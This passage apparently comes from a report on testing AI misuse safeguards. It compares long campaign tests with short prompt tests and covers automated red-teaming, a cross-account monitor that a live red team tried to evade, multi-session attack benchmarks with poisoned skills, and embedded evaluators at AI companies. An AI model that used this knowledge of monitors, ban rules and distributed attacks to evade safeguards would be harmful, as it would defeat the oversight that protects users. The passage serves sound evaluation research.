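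If safeguards change during the test, testers need to record every version so that they can tell patches apart from new models. A patch that follows the defender's written rules is part of what the test measures, but a new model released halfway through is not, so campaigns before and after its release should have separate results. The platform in *ACEA* (2026) ran one attacker program for 30 rounds against each defence and target but did not record which model was behind each defence. The researchers later had to work this out from the timing of requests in another log, which might be impossible in a test with dozens of patches over 28 days.

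Two companies' results would also differ if one gave its attackers five accounts and the other fifty, or if one banned accounts after three flags because its honest users ask less sensitive questions. Publishing the attackers' budget and the rate of wrongly blocked users would make the results easier to compare, but they still wouldn't be equivalent unless the attackers were equally skilled, which is hard to arrange with people.

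Automated attackers reduce some of these costs. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that a red-teaming product ran 674 attacks with 7,727 trials in about three hours, work that its developers say would otherwise take weeks. They were evaluating their own product, but any program could plausibly send thousands of prompts in an afternoon. Automation would also make hundreds of campaigns affordable, and each could start with exactly the same attacker.

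Automation speeds up the attacker's work, but a reviewer still needs hours to look at a flag, and retraining a classifier may take a day. If an attacker program finishes its 600 prompts in an hour, no patch can arrive in time. Testers could speed up the clock for both sides, so that each simulated day lasts six minutes and 28 days take just under three hours. They would then have to simulate the reviewers and prepare the patches in advance, so the test wouldn't measure how well people respond to an attack they haven't seen before.

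An uncompressed defender is the right choice when a company wants to know how much harm an attacker could do before anyone there reacts, since real attackers can use programs too. A test at human pace is more informative about attackers who work by hand, wait between attempts or depend on methods that others publish.

### Existing steps towards such a test

Wong called for dynamic and stateful evaluation in July 2025 but warned that it might shut out university researchers. As models become more capable and refuse more requests, testers have to use more dangerous material to learn anything, and such material is hard to share openly.

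*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, from May 2026, comes closest to a campaign test. Its main experiment inserted 50 attacks, each spread over several accounts, into harmless traffic and repeated this five times with different traffic. A monitor that compares requests across accounts caught attacks about 30% earlier than one that reads each conversation alone. The attacks were recorded in advance, so they couldn't react to the monitor.

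The researchers then added a live red team, which had full knowledge of how the monitor worked and spent two months trying to get past it. The red team's findings helped improve the monitor. It also turned out to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts. A test with one account per attacker could not have revealed this. But attackers could open as many accounts as they liked, so the study doesn't measure how much a ban would hinder them.

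Other benchmarks from 2026 contain fewer of the parts. *AgentCanary* (2026) includes 77 tasks in which an attack unfolds over several sessions in steps that each look harmless. For most of the models, only poisoned skills were harder. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.1 overall on these tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 70.5, and GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 57.6. The tasks measure whether the agent itself notices the accumulating danger, not how well a company can find and ban an attacker. Azarafrooz's benchmark tests the monitor instead, but it uses fixed messages, and according to its documentation, a score supports no claim about rates in real traffic.

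### Outsiders with access to the records

Only the company that runs a service has its full logs, ban records and patch history. Independent testers would therefore need to work inside the company to run a campaign test, and two companies began to admit some in autumn 2026.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six people are involved and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require them to remove some sensitive information.

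The first result shows how much that right can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not about the company's safeguards against misuse. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under a similar rule, the report of a campaign test might include the 30% but omit the ban rules and account budgets that readers need to interpret it. There would be a reasonable argument for that secrecy, since knowing exactly how many flags lead to a ban would help attackers.

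In September, Anthropic announced a partnership in which Accenture will red-team models and test their safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the first assessments cover models "during training and internal use". They therefore examine whether models misbehave inside OpenAI and leave out attacks by customers on released products.

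These visits are long enough to suit a campaign test, but the access would suit one less well. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and the arrangement is not comparable to an employee's access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, and MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI declined, which would show readers what it could not examine.

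Apollo Research's argument for such access applies equally to persistent attackers. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. These procedures determine whether the company's monitors cover every use and how it responds to worrying behaviour. An outsider who receives only a finished model can't test either.

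### What short tests still do better

Short episodes are still useful. A company that patches its safeguards every day can't wait 28 days to find out whether today's patch broke something. It can send the same 2,000 harmful prompts before and after the patch and compare each pair of answers. If 20 prompts that used to fail now succeed and none have changed the other way, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all 20 would go the same way only about twice in a million tries. Short tests can also cover more harmful goals. If a weakness affects 1% of goals, 2,000 prompts with different goals would encounter it about 20 times, while 20 campaigns with one goal each would have about an 82% chance of missing it.

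Episodes are also better for comparing models, because everyone can run enough identical prompts to detect small differences. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed collections of attacks are useful for this purpose but argues that a red team should also look for new failures. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point about the evaluators at Anthropic, saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

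Short tests also help explain the results of long ones. If attackers start to succeed more often in the third week of a campaign test, the cause could be a faulty patch or something the attackers have learned. Sending a fixed set of prompts every day from accounts with a clean record would help show which. If these prompts also start to succeed, the safeguards have weakened, but if they keep failing, the attackers have probably improved.

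That fixed set should include successful prompts from old campaigns. Replaying them can show which old weaknesses the company has reopened and needs to repair, but it can't measure how a new defence would do against a live attacker. If a replayed prompt fails, the company knows only that this exact wording no longer works.
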